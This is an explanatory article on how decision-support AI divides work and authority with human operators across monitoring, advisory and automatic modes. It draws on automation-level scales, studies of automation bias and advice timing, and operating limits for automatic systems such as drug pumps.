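# How a decision-support AI switches between monitoring, advisory and automatic operation

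## The three modes and what sets them apart

A decision-support AI is a program that helps a person run something such as a sector of airspace, a power grid, a hospital ward or a ship. The operator is the person who works with the AI and is responsible for the task. Many of these AIs can work in more than one mode. A mode is a division of work and authority that stays in force until a person or the system itself changes it. In monitoring mode, the AI watches and informs while the operator decides and acts. In advisory mode, it recommends an action and waits for approval. In automatic mode, it acts by itself within limits that people set beforehand.

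The speed assistant in a modern car is a small example. A camera reads the road signs. In the simplest setting, the dashboard shows the limit and flashes when the car exceeds it, and the driver adjusts the speed. In another setting, the cruise control offers the new limit as its next target, and the car keeps its old speed until the driver presses a button to accept. Some cars can also adopt the new limit and slow down by themselves, and a driver who disagrees has to cancel or press the accelerator. The settings use the same camera and software but differ in the driver's job, and in particular in what the car does if the driver does nothing.

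### From a list of abilities to a scale of authority

People were arguing about how to divide work between humans and machines long before computers reached the control room. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) drew up a research plan for American air traffic control and started with this question. They thought people were better at noticing faint signals (the eye can see a match flare fifteen miles away on a dark night), recognising familiar things in unfamiliar conditions, improvising, applying old experience to a new emergency, and reasoning from cases to a principle. They thought machines were better at speed, strength, routine work, calculation, short-term storage and doing several things at once. As evidence on speed, they cited measurements of pilots who were blindfolded and disoriented in flight,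 then shown the instrument panel. The pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin correcting. The list has aged less well than the group's warning that nobody could foresee what machines might one day do.

A list of abilities gives one answer, which engineers fix when they build the system. It offers little to an operator who wants the machine to do more this afternoon than it did this morning. That takes a way of describing degrees, and Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, supplied one while studying remote-controlled underwater vehicles. Their scale has ten levels. In the version that became standard they run roughly like this:

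1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and acts.
2. The computer lays out all the options.
3. It cuts the options down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It suggests one and carries it out if the person says yes.
6. It announces an action and carries it out unless the person objects within a set time.
7. It acts, and always reports afterwards.
8. It acts, and reports if the person asks.
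9. It acts, and its own program settles whether to report.
10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

The 1978 scale covers deciding and acting, but almost none of the work that comes before them, where much useful automation happens. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. A hospital bedside monitor may collect the patient's pulse and oxygen readings with no human help, do part of the work of spotting a dangerous trend, and leave the choice of treatment wholly to the doctor. Such a monitor would rate near the bottom of the 1978 scale, even though it heavily automates the early functions and leaves only the later ones entirely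 to people.

### Four questions

Four things are enough to define a mode: who watches the situation, who chooses the action, who executes it, and what happens if the operator does nothing.

In monitoring mode, the assistant watches the situation and informs the operator, who chooses what to do and does it. If the operator does nothing, the assistant may repeat its message or make it louder, but it takes no action to change the situation.

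In advisory mode, the assistant watches and recommends an action. The operator then approves the recommendation, rejects it or does something else. Some assistants only print the advice and leave the operator to act on it, while others carry it out when the operator presses a key. If the operator does nothing, no action follows.

In automatic mode the assistant watches, chooses an action and carries it out within its operating limits, which are set beforehand and define the tasks, actions, times and conditions it may handle. If the operator does nothing, the action goes ahead.

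| Mode | Place on the ten levels | Gathering and analysing | Choosing | Acting | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 1 | Assistant informs, operator interprets | Operator | Operator | No action |
| Advisory | 2 to 5, most clearly 4 and 5 | Mostly assistant | Assistant proposes, operator decides | Operator, or assistant after approval | No action |
| Automatic | 6 and 7 | Assistant | Assistant, within limits | Assistant | The action goes ahead |

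The table puts monitoring mode at level 1, where the computer is said to give no help, because the scale counts only help with deciding and acting. Automatic mode stops at level 7 because its definition here includes a working way to stop the assistant, without which the operator is no longer responsible for the task in any useful sense. At levels 8 and 9 the assistant still acts on the operator's silence, but operators can hardly stop an action they don't hear about. At level 10, objecting makes no difference.

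Recent schemes divide the modes in much the same way, under different names. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for software security, includes a level at which the machine proposes and a person decides and acts. At another level, the machine prepares an action and executes it after explicit approval. At a third, it acts alone on reversible, bounded actions while a person can veto or halt it in real time. By the four questions, the first two levels are advisory, since they differ only in who executes the action, and the third is automatic. *SCAN* (2026), a framework for dividing work with generative AI, separates automation from looser forms of help by who holds control and who is responsible for the reasoning, and expressly not by how sophisticated the tool is. It is right to exclude sophistication, since a thermostat runs in automatic mode and a system that diagnoses better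 than a specialist may never leave advisory mode.

### What silence does

An operator who has not answered may agree, but may also be reading the message, talking to someone else, out of the room, or cut off by a broken data link. The assistant usually cannot tell which. In all these cases, it holds off under an approval rule and proceeds under a veto rule. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of token human oversight, draws a similar distinction when it asks whether a system needs a positive instruction from the human before it proceeds.

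Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 proposals, 950 good and 50 bad, and the operator misses one in ten of each but judges the rest perfectly. If the assistant needs approval to act, 95 good actions and all 50 bad ones never happen. If it proceeds unless vetoed, all 950 good actions happen, along with 5 bad ones. A more attentive operator would miss fewer proposals under either rule, but the rule alone determines whether a missed proposal is blocked or carried out.

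Whether 5 wrong actions are worse than 95 missing ones depends on the work. The wrong actions may well be worse for drug doses, but the missing ones are worse for emergency braking. Rasmussen and Goodstein (1987), in *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems*, describe plant emergencies in which the time to react is so short, or the consequences so serious, that designers do not leave control to people. In a reactor or on a motorway, doing nothing can be the worst choice available. The silence test can therefore identify which mode a system is in, but not which mode suits the work.

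This question alone doesn't distinguish monitoring from advisory mode, because nothing happens in either without the operator. Telling them apart also requires asking who chooses.

### Cases that strain the definitions

A recommendation with a timer can be advisory or automatic, depending on what happens when the time runs out. For example, a screen might show a recommended route change, "accept" and "reject" buttons, and a countdown, with the system making the change at zero. By the silence test this is automatic mode, level 6 on the old scale, even though the display looks like a recommendation. The countdown is a veto window, the time between the announcement of an action and its execution, in which the operator can stop it. If the recommendation disappeared at zero instead, the same screen would be advisory. A designer can turn one into the other with a single line of code, without changing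 anything the operator sees before zero, which is a good reason to write the default on the button.

An alert that leaves only one possible response is harder to classify. The cockpit warning "pull up" in a sense reports a fact about the ground, but pilots don't treat it as information to weigh. Rasmussen and Goodstein observe that messages to operators range from neutral statements through advice and instructions to something like direct orders, and that the form of a message, apart from its content, allocates authority and responsibility. Purely neutral information about how a plant works creates little doubt about who is deciding, but doubt begins once designers start to guide the decision. By that reasoning, an alert that names or plainly implies a single action belongs to advisory mode, whatever its maker calls it, because the assistant has already chosen the action. An alert such as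 "pressure falling in line 3", which leaves several sensible responses open, belongs to monitoring mode. Some alerts will fall in between, and the same alert may leave a novice only one option but an expert several.

The opposite case is an assistant that offers options without choosing among them. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions, a tool in the control room of a power-grid company. It computes a range of possible measures and presents evidence for and against each, instead of giving a single recommendation that the operator can only accept or reject. This is meant to keep operators using their own expertise and to prevent them from relying on the tool too much or too little. GridOptions sits at the lower edge of advisory mode. The operator chooses, but from a list the software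 produced, so a measure missing from that list is unlikely to be chosen.

An operator in advisory mode might approve all two hundred recommendations in a shift, each within a second. The mode is still advisory, because the work stops when the operator is away, but the operator is not really choosing. This weakness is called automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or its silence, without adequate checking. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which ranks AI agents by the role left to the user, lists preventing "meaningless approvals" among the open questions for systems that ask the user to approve their riskier steps. For the same reason, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* requires that the person see the evidence, its origin and its uncertainty, and form a view before seeing the machine's recommendation. Defining the modes does not cure automation bias, but it helps distinguish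 it from a badly chosen default. A system with the wrong default needs a different mode, while an operator who approves without checking needs fewer requests, better evidence or more time.

Finally, a single assistant can be automatic for one task and advisory for another, so a mode describes how an assistant handles a particular task. A car may brake by itself in an emergency but only suggest a faster route. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, made the same point about military systems in a passage quoted in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013). It said that a mission consists of changing functions, many of them running at once, and that each can have its own division between human and computer. The mode can even change between steps of the same task. At the approver level in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an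 agent carries out ordinary steps alone and stops for permission at consequential ones, so it is automatic for the former and advisory for the latter. This arrangement works only as well as the rule that sorts the steps, and the framework leaves open how an agent should recognise a consequential step that the user did not specify in advance.

### Two meanings of "monitoring"

In monitoring mode, a person does the work and the AI watches. Much of the literature on automation uses "monitoring" for nearly the opposite arrangement, in which a machine does the work and a person watches it. That arrangement belongs to automatic mode, and calling it "supervising" is less likely to cause confusion.

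Fitts and colleagues discussed both people monitoring machines and machines monitoring people on one page. They considered a future system of fully automatic control with a human standing by, and thought it a poor idea because people who are inactive for long stretches grow bored and inattentive and sometimes fall asleep. An alarm that woke the operator at the moment of failure would not help much, because nobody can make intelligent decisions about traffic without having followed it for some time. They concluded that, as a rule, machines should monitor people, though the foreword to their report includes a prediction that readers would dispute this. Their example was the railways, where people had long been responsible for moving traffic along while automatic equipment did most of the work of preventing collisions.

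But they wanted more than monitoring mode. They asked for equipment that would make it impossible to break basic safety rules, such as the rule against assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. A machine that alerts the controller to such a mistake is in monitoring mode, but one that blocks the assignment has acted, so it is in automatic mode with very narrow limits.

Industry mostly went the other way. By the time of the National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983), automation had for fifteen years been creating jobs with very high responsibility and very little to do. Rasmussen and Goodstein describe a common example in which designers who do not fully trust an automatic safety system tell the operators to check that it works and to step in if it fails. To judge when stepping in is right, the operators need to know the reasons behind the design.

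In shipping, the *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) distinguishes remote control, in which a person on shore steers the vessel in real time, from remote supervision, in which the vessel steers itself and the person monitors it and intervenes only when needed. Some remote supervisors keep evaluating the situation and decide whether to take over, while others wait for a request from the system. When the system proposes a manoeuvre, the supervisor can "accept or override" it. A person accepts a recommendation but overrides an action that would otherwise happen, so someone has to decide what the ship does when the supervisor does neither.

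### Who changes the mode, and what the change is meant to protect

Bradshaw and colleagues trace the idea of changing the division of work during operation to the observation that how well a person or a machine suits a task varies with time and circumstances. Systems whose independence either party can change while they run are said to have adjustable autonomy. They include adaptive automation, in which the system itself changes the mode, and adaptable automation, in which only the operator does.

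A car that suspends its lane-keeping when the camera loses the road markings is adaptive in that respect. A driver who switches lane-keeping off before a stretch of roadworks is using adaptable automation. Mixed arrangements are common. The system may propose a change for the operator to confirm, the operator may decide beforehand which changes the system can make alone, or the system may be free to reduce its own authority but have to ask before increasing it. CODA, an assistant for air traffic controllers, is an adaptive design, while PACT, a scheme by which a military pilot authorises a cockpit assistant task by task, is closer to a mixed one. Leyli-abadi and colleagues list the selection of an interaction mode among the eight basic functions of their framework, alongside functions such as anticipating events and monitoring the AI's behaviour. The distinction between adaptive and adaptable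 automation describes who changes the mode and doesn't settle the long dispute over who should.

Automation is adaptive or adaptable depending on who changes the mode, while advisory and automatic mode differ in whether the assistant itself acts on the task. If an assistant moves itself from monitoring to advisory because alarms are piling up, the automation is adaptive, but the assistant takes no action on the task and the operator still approves every step. If an operator hands a task over completely and is the only one able to take it back, the automation is adaptable and in automatic mode.

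Systems usually change modes because of the operator's state, which the field describes mainly in terms of workload and situation awareness. Workload is the share of a person's mental capacity that the current tasks take up. Situation awareness is perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. An operator can have only part of it. For example, a controller may see two aircraft on the display without noticing that their paths converge, or may notice that but misjudge when. *Human-automation interaction research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) treats the classification of an operator's state as its own research problem, alongside the history of adaptive automation. This is reasonable because a system that changes modes based on workload needs some way to estimate it.

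Handing work to the machine can lower workload without also lowering awareness, the loss that Fitts and colleagues feared for the idle watcher. In a laboratory control task, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* found lower workload and higher situation awareness when the machine took over selecting among options, though overall performance improved only slightly. Performance was significantly worse when human and machine generated the options jointly than when either did so alone. One laboratory task does not settle what would happen in a control tower, but these results count against assuming that moving up a level has a single, predictable effect, or that joint work is always better than solo work.

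### Are levels the wrong description?

That kind of result is partly why some researchers want to abandon levels of autonomy. Bradshaw and colleagues attacked the idea after the Defense Science Board had advised the Pentagon to stop debating how to define the levels. They report that the Board's task force unanimously found the definitions irrelevant to the real problems.

Their first complaint is that "autonomy" mixes two properties: self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to manage a task without help, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. Giving a machine more freedom than it can handle invites over-trust, while restricting a capable machine wastes its abilities. Such waste occurred with early Mars rovers, because NASA did not fully trust their advanced capabilities and had a large team of engineers manage them step by step. A single scale cannot show the gap between the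 two properties. The complaint is correct, and it also applies to the three modes, which describe only freedom. Someone who knows that an assistant is in automatic mode knows what it has been permitted to do, but not whether the permission was wise.

They also object that the levels do not form a consistent order, that they encourage people to think of work as sequential when much of it is simultaneous, and that they give designers little guidance. The deepest objection is that a scale suggests work can be moved from a person to a machine without changing anything else, which Bradshaw and colleagues call the substitution myth. Automating a subtask creates new dependencies, and the people involved then need to observe, understand and predict what the machine is doing. The levels do not specify how a machine should meet that need, so two assistants at level 7 may differ enormously in how well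 they report what they are doing.

Technology and Society carries a similar criticism of the levels of driving automation, that they point in one direction with no examination of whether the destination is desirable. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports on a special journal issue on the subject, which opened with a critical paper by David Kaber, a human-factors engineer. In their reply, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that models built on human information processing may fail to describe what operators do in complex systems, and that their predictions then differ from what researchers observe there. STS Roundtable reprints Sheridan's own remark from 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than anyone expected.

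The argument for modes has to be narrower than the old claim for levels. It is that an operator under pressure needs to know what the assistant will do next, but can hold only a few possibilities in mind. If designers could set each of the four functions to any of ten levels, one task would have 10,000 configurations, and no one could remember which was on. An operator can at least remember which of a handful of stable states is on, if each has a name and a known default.

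Two papers offer some support for the view that a few levels are enough. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) found only five of the ten levels in use among tools for exploring data jointly with a computer, and argues for fitting the level to the task, the users and the circumstances. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (2025) notes the many fine-grained taxonomies but uses only three levels of AI involvement. These papers show how many levels builders and authors manage with, but neither tests how many an operator can keep track of on a night shift.

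The defence is weaker when an assistant handles several tasks, because each task has its own mode. An assistant with five tasks and three modes for each has 243 possible combinations, which is fewer than 10,000 but still far too many. Three modes stay memorable only if designers group the tasks into a few sensible packages instead of letting every setting vary freely.

The critics are right that levels make a bad roadmap and a thin description of teamwork, and a designer who has chosen a mode still has most of the design to do. But the critics give no reason to think that operators can do without knowing the default, and if anything they argue the opposite. One of their main targets is what Woods calls "strong silent automation", capable machinery that fails to signal what it is doing or about to do. An operator cannot tell what will happen if they leave such a machine alone.

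## How people judge when the assistant watches, advises or acts

An operator can know which mode is on and still decide badly. People treat advice differently when they get it before forming a view, and they think less about a problem once someone has named a solution. Most experiments on this compare help that points out a problem with help that names an action, which is roughly the difference between monitoring and advisory mode. Researchers use automatic mode mainly as a benchmark, to see how well the machine would have done alone.

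### A model of one operator's habits

The Cognitive Shadow, a prototype from Thales Research and Technology Canada, is designed to predict what a particular operator would normally do, whereas most decision aids are designed to find the right answer. Salvan et al. (2022) discuss its use for pilots who must choose between landing and going around after an unstable approach. Experts make this decision by judgement, and nobody has managed to reduce it to rules.

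In policy capturing, the operator works through a long series of cases. For a task such as avoiding bad weather, each case might give the storm's severity and movement, the fuel on board and the fuel that each diversion would burn. The tool records these features and the operator's choice, then fits a statistical or machine-learning model that predicts the choice from the features. The model keeps the consistent pattern in the operator's choices and discards one-off deviations as noise.

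When a new case arrives, the model predicts what the operator will decide. In shadowing, the operator decides first, and the tool shows its prediction only if the decision differs from it. In recommendation, the tool shows its prediction before the operator decides. The tool cannot act in either setting. Recommendation is ordinary advisory mode. Shadowing resembles monitoring mode until the operator's decision differs from the prediction, and even then that decision stands unless the operator changes it.

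It may seem odd that a prediction of someone's choice could improve it. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* gives the reason, which is that people apply their own knowledge inconsistently. If we leave aside whatever a person knows that a linear formula cannot capture, the accuracy of their judgement is roughly

accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ

where G is how well the person's weighting of the evidence matches the real pattern, Rₑ is how predictable the outcome is from that evidence, and Rₛ is how consistently the person applies the weighting. A model of the person has the same G and Rₑ, but its Rₛ is 1. With illustrative values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.75, the person scores 0.54 and the model of the person scores 0.72. Psychologists call replacing the judge with the model "bootstrapping". The Cognitive Shadow keeps the judge and uses the model to catch lapses.

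The same formula shows that such a tool cannot correct an operator's consistent errors. An operator who always underrates slow aircraft has a low G, and the model copies this error, so the tool repeats it every time.

*Comparing Two Decision Support Modes Using the Cognitive Shadow Online Policy-Capturing System* (Lafond, Labonté and colleagues, 2020) tested shadowing, recommendation and no support in a simulation where participants evaluated the threat posed by aircraft. Recommendation gave no advantage over no support. Shadowing made both the participants and the tool's model of them more accurate, and participants stayed more accurate when the researchers removed the tool without warning. Neither setting changed workload. Participants trusted shadowing less at first, but the difference soon faded.

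The two settings are easy to compare because they use the same kind of model and differ mainly in whether the person or the tool goes first. The gain persisted, which suggests that shadowing had made people more consistent rather than just supporting them while it was on. The model may have improved more in shadowing because it learned from choices people made unaided, whereas in recommendation its own predictions influence the choices it then learns from. However, this was one simulated task, and the gain may not last through a month of shifts.

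In a later study of the tool, *Inverse Counterfactual for AI-Assisted Decision Support* (Ramon Alaman, Lafond and colleagues, 2025), 44 students and employees of a Canadian university chose between staying on course and three diversions around bad weather. After 130 such choices and a further training exercise, they faced 20 new cases with the tool in its shadowing setting. For the half of participants whose models had learned only from ordinary choices, the model matched 71.8% of first choices and 85.9% of final ones. The tool displayed a recommendation only when it differed from the participant's choice, so these figures imply that it interrupted in 28% of cases and that people accepted its recommendation in half of those.

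The other half had models trained partly on cases that participants had edited until their second-best option became the better one. The researchers hoped this would locate the boundary between two choices more precisely, but these models matched only 58.9% of first choices. By the same calculation, people accepted about a third of their recommendations. When the researchers built both kinds of model for every participant as a check, the difference was smaller (67.5% against 63.6%) and not statistically significant.

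It is hard to tell whether accepting half the interruptions improved participants' decisions. Each participant decided how much fuel and distance from the storm mattered, so within the safety limits there was no correct answer to score against. Someone who accepted a recommendation may have corrected a slip, or may have abandoned an unusual choice they had good reason to make. The experiment also had no group that saw recommendations first, so it cannot confirm the 2020 result about which setting is better.

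### Naming the move or flagging the moment

Chess has correct answers, or nearly so, because engines play far better than any person. Poulidis and three colleagues used it to compare two kinds of help, in an experiment they summarise in INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* About 300 players from 55 countries took part, from amateurs to professionals, and 36 held official master titles. They played full games under three conditions. In some games, the software showed them the best move at certain critical moments, which the researchers call an action signal. In others, it flagged the same moments as important without naming a move, which they call an attention signal. In the rest, the players had no help.

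Action signals led to the best immediate moves, but the same players then made more mistakes and took longer to decide on the moves that followed. Attention signals improved the immediate move less, but the play after it was also stronger. Both kinds of signal were still better than no help. Expert players got over 70% of the benefit of action signals from attention signals alone. Weaker players got less from attention signals, presumably because knowing that a position needs careful thought is of limited use to players who can't find the right move.

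The researchers attributed the later decline to reduced effort. Players moved quickly when the software gave them the answer, then had to resume a game they had stopped thinking about. One participant said, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating."

That may not be the whole explanation. The best move in a position is best only if the player follows it up correctly, and *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) points out that people often can't. Suppose a sacrifice gives a perfect player an 80% chance of winning but gives a particular player only 45%, because she will miss the quiet move needed three turns later. A duller move gives her 60%. Recommending the sacrifice lowers her chance of winning by 15 percentage points, even though it is the best move under perfect play and she puts full effort into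 every move.

Laziness and unfamiliar positions would both cause a decline after action signals, and neither would affect players who had found their own move. But the remedies differ. If operators are putting in less effort, the assistant should let them think before it names an action. If they have trouble following up on the recommended action, it should recommend one they can carry through, even when a stronger one exists. For example, a hospital algorithm should not recommend a demanding treatment to a ward that lacks the staff to monitor it, however attentive the doctors are.

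Chess makes attention signals look more useful than they would be in other work. The engine rarely flags the wrong moment, whereas many real alarms are false and people learn to discount them. A chess player who sees a flag also knows that the position is critical and that a careful search will be rewarded, while an operator who sees an alert about falling pressure can't be sure that a good response exists. The later decline after explicit advice seems more likely to carry over, since operators also have to live with the consequences of an action that someone else chose.

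### Asking for the operator's plan first

The Cognitive Shadow's shadowing setting needs a model of the operator, which takes many past decisions to build. A language model can work from a written plan instead. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built such an assistant, ExtendAI, for an investment task. Users write down which funds they plan to buy or sell, and why. The assistant returns their text with its comments inserted in bold, pointing out gaps such as overlapping funds. The researchers told it not to recommend specific funds, but in early tests it sometimes did.

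They compared it with RecommendAI, which lists funds to add or remove when the user presses a button. Both used GPT-4o. The 21 participants, nearly all of whom had invested in such funds, built a portfolio from 31 funds for an imaginary cautious 40-year-old. They started without help, then revised the portfolio twice, once with each assistant in random order, using invented news and prices.

| Average or share of participants | RecommendAI | ExtendAI |
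|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Funds examined, out of 31 | 12.9 | 19.7 |
| Countries added to the portfolio | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Felt confident before seeing the outcome | 86% | 67% |
| Felt satisfied after seeing the outcome | 43% | 67% |
| Gained new insights | 67% | 52% |

People with RecommendAI were more confident beforehand but less satisfied afterwards than people with ExtendAI. They took 45% of their trades from RecommendAI's list. With ExtendAI, 23% of trades differed from the plan the participant had submitted, so its comments changed some minds. ExtendAI also led to a more even spread across countries, but RecommendAI did slightly better across industries. Participants split evenly over which they preferred.

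These differences are small compared with the variation between people (the standard deviation for countries added was 5.9 with ExtendAI), and Reicherts and colleagues chose not to run significance tests on such a small sample. The two assistants also differed in several ways. ExtendAI made people write for more than eight minutes, which accounts for almost all the extra time, and RecommendAI named specific products. Some of ExtendAI's benefit may come from the writing. A follow-up paper, *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), reports that putting their reasoning into words helped some participants by itself. It also reports that participants seemed to feel more ownership of their decisions with ExtendAI, and tended to blame the AI for disappointing results with RecommendAI.

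The follow-up also gives the case for recommending early. A recommendation helps people get started and shows them options they had not considered, but it also anchors them strongly, which may hold back their own reasoning. Someone faced with 31 unfamiliar funds may want that anchor, and an air traffic controller with two converging aircraft does not have eight minutes to write a rationale.

### Following bad advice and missing what it leaves out

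Automation bias produces errors of commission, in which an operator follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which an operator misses a problem because the assistant raised no alarm. Monitoring mode mainly raises the risk of omissions, since people who rely on alerts may stop looking between them. Advisory mode raises the risk of both, because a recommendation also draws attention away from whatever it does not mention.

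An acceptance rate does not measure either error. The 45% of trades taken from RecommendAI and the half of the Cognitive Shadow's interruptions that people accepted include good advice. To find commission errors, researchers have to compare what people do when the advice is wrong with what they do unaided.

*Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a review for the French data-protection authority, describes an experiment by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians chose treatments for fictitious psychiatric patients, with or without recommendations from a decision-support system. Clinicians who saw the recommendations performed about as well overall as those who didn't, and both groups did worse than the system alone. When the recommendation contradicted a panel of experts, clinicians who saw it did worse than those who didn't. Since overall performance was about equal,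 good recommendations must have helped about as much as bad ones harmed. Clinicians who knew such systems well followed the recommendations less, whether they were right or wrong, so familiarity made them warier but no better at telling good recommendations from bad.

Another experiment in Barot's review, by Gaube and colleagues, suggests that awe of computers is not the reason people follow bad advice. Doctors received diagnostic advice labelled as coming from an AI or from a person, though people had written all of it. The more expert doctors rated the "AI" advice lower, but the quality of the advice affected their diagnoses whichever label it carried. Barot infers that they may have followed the advice because they had not settled on a diagnosis before reading it. If so, bad advice from a colleague would do similar damage, and a label warning that the text came from an AI would not prevent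 it. Asking people to decide first might prevent it, which fits the result for shadowing.

Good advice can also make people check less carefully. Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters judged applicants' mathematical ability from their résumés, with AI help of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI made worse judgments than those with the weaker one. They spent less time on each résumé and followed the recommendations blindly, while the recruiters with the weaker AI stayed critical and improved. Upgrading the assistant could therefore make the operator's approval a less reliable check, and a designer who had tested that approval with an older model would have to test it again.

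People also sometimes rely too little on algorithms. In forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who had watched an algorithm make mistakes preferred human forecasts, although the human error rate was up to twice as high. The same person can both underuse and overuse an AI's advice. A researcher interviewed by MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, found that people reading chest X-rays generally gave the AI's assessment too little weight, but also treated it as independent evidence even though the AI had looked at the same image.

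The second habit, counting the AI's reading as fresh evidence, can make a doctor overestimate the chance of disease. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 4, and the doctor's reading of the X-ray triples those odds to 3 to 4, or 43%. The AI's reading of the image also triples the odds. A doctor who counts this as fresh evidence arrives at 9 to 4, or 69%. But if the AI detected only what the doctor had already seen, the right figure is still 43%. The same researcher found that when the AI was uncertain, readers who saw its assessment were less accurate than readers who had no AI.

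### Better than the person, or better than either?

"The assistant improved decisions" can mean two things. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research, separates augmentation, in which a person with AI does better than the same person without it, from synergy, in which the pair does better than the person alone and the AI alone. With H for the person's score, A for the AI's and T for the team's:

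augmentation = T − H

synergy = T − (the higher of H and A)

If the person scores 70 alone, the AI 85 alone and the pair 80, then augmentation is 10 and synergy is −5. The pair does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Pairs tended to gain when the person alone was better than the AI and to lose when the AI alone was better.

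The pooled experiments predate today's systems, so their average result is out of date. The pattern behind the average is more useful, and it becomes more worrying as AI improves, because there are more tasks where the person's contribution lowers the score. The average also doesn't apply to every design, because the experiments combined people and machines in many different ways. The work on shadowing and attention signals suggests that how they are combined matters a great deal.

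*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* finds that chess researchers have paid little attention to synergy, and recommends measuring person, AI and team separately wherever the outcome allows. By that standard, the chess experiment with action and attention signals shows only augmentation, because the engine alone would have beaten every player in it, with or without signals. The Cognitive Shadow also shows only augmentation, since Lafond and colleagues measured its benefit against unaided people. Augmentation is the right test when the aim is competent people, because the AI's own score is not a meaningful comparison for human learning.

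### Is advisory mode the safe middle setting?

Designers who distrust automatic mode but want more than alerts often have the system give advice that a person must approve. The attractive argument for this is that people can use the machine's knowledge, catch its mistakes and ignore its advice, so the worst possible result is the decision they would have made anyway.

Advice can make people's decisions worse. Clinicians who saw wrong recommendations and X-ray readers who saw uncertain ones did worse than people with no advice. Once people have read a recommendation, they can't go back to judging the case as if they hadn't. Advice may still help on average, as it did in chess, but an average gain doesn't rule out harm.

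Approval relies heavily on people catching mistakes, which they do only some of the time. The comparison of approval and veto rules assumed 1,000 proposals, 50 of them bad and one in ten overlooked. If the operator wrongly accepts 40% of the bad proposals they look at, 18 bad actions happen under the approval rule instead of none, and 23 happen under the veto rule instead of 5. Approval still prevents the 5 that nobody looked at, but most of its apparent safety came from the operator's judgement.

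At the extreme, human approval becomes a formality. Barot describes a 2023 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union on SCHUFA, a German company that supplied banks with credit scores. Bank employees formally decided on each loan, but because they systematically relied on the score, the court treated the scoring itself as an automated decision. In this report's terms, the bank was using a nominally advisory system almost automatically, without the limits and safeguards it might have demanded of an openly automatic one.

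The argument also assumes that each decision stands alone. The chess players' later mistakes count against this, and any test that scores only the recommended decision will overlook them. An operator who has approved a reroute still has to manage the traffic it creates. (The loss of skill over months, and the difficulty of resuming control from an automatic system, are larger versions of the same problem.)

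A narrower case for requiring approval remains. It guarantees that the AI does not act when the operator is absent, and it suits work where the operator knows things that the AI does not. Reicherts and colleagues give the examples of a family's circumstances in social care and a patient's preferences in medicine. Where the operator sees only the same data as a more accurate machine, the evidence gives little reason to expect approval to improve the result, and some reason to expect it to make the result worse. This supports using automatic mode within tight limits in such cases, provided that doing nothing is not safer and the machine remains accurate in service.

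An assistant can also gather information without recommending an action. Reicherts and colleagues describe a study by Zhang and colleagues of pilots deciding where to divert. The pilots' main difficulty was pulling together data from several sources rather than interpreting it. They were more accepting of an assistant that gathered the data and highlighted the constraints at nearby airports than of one that recommended an airport, and they over-relied on it less. They decided faster when the assistant did both.

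## The limits within which the assistant may act

Automatic mode is only as safe as the operating limits people set beforehand. These limits are separate from the assistant's goal, mode and competence. For example, a drug pump in intensive care might have the goal of keeping a patient's average blood pressure above 65 mmHg. In automatic mode, it adjusts the drip by itself, and a nurse can stop it. Its limits allow it to adjust one drug, by no more than 10% at a time, for up to four hours, while the pressure sensor gives a clean signal. Its competence is how well it keeps the pressure above that level.

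Any of these can change while the others stay the same. A doctor may change the goal by raising the target to 75. A nurse may switch the pump to advisory mode, and the 10% cap then applies to what it recommends. If tests show that the pump's competence with children is poor, it will still treat them until someone adds an age limit.

### What the limits can specify

The simplest limit is a list of tasks the assistant may perform. CODA, the air traffic control assistant, has rules for which tasks it may take on, and the permission settings of coding agents serve a similar purpose. Designers can also restrict what the assistant does within a task. For example, an infusion pump might be allowed to change the rate of one drug but never to start a second.

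A cap on the size of each change needs a cap on the total change as well, because small steps compound. If a pump may raise the rate by 10% every five minutes, twelve steps multiply it by 1.1¹², or about 3.1, within an hour.

Whether an action is reversible depends on how much time is allowed for reversing it. A nurse can turn down a drip at once, but the drug already in the patient's blood keeps working for some minutes. A limit that allows "reversible actions only" means little until someone specifies how quickly the action must be reversible and by whom.

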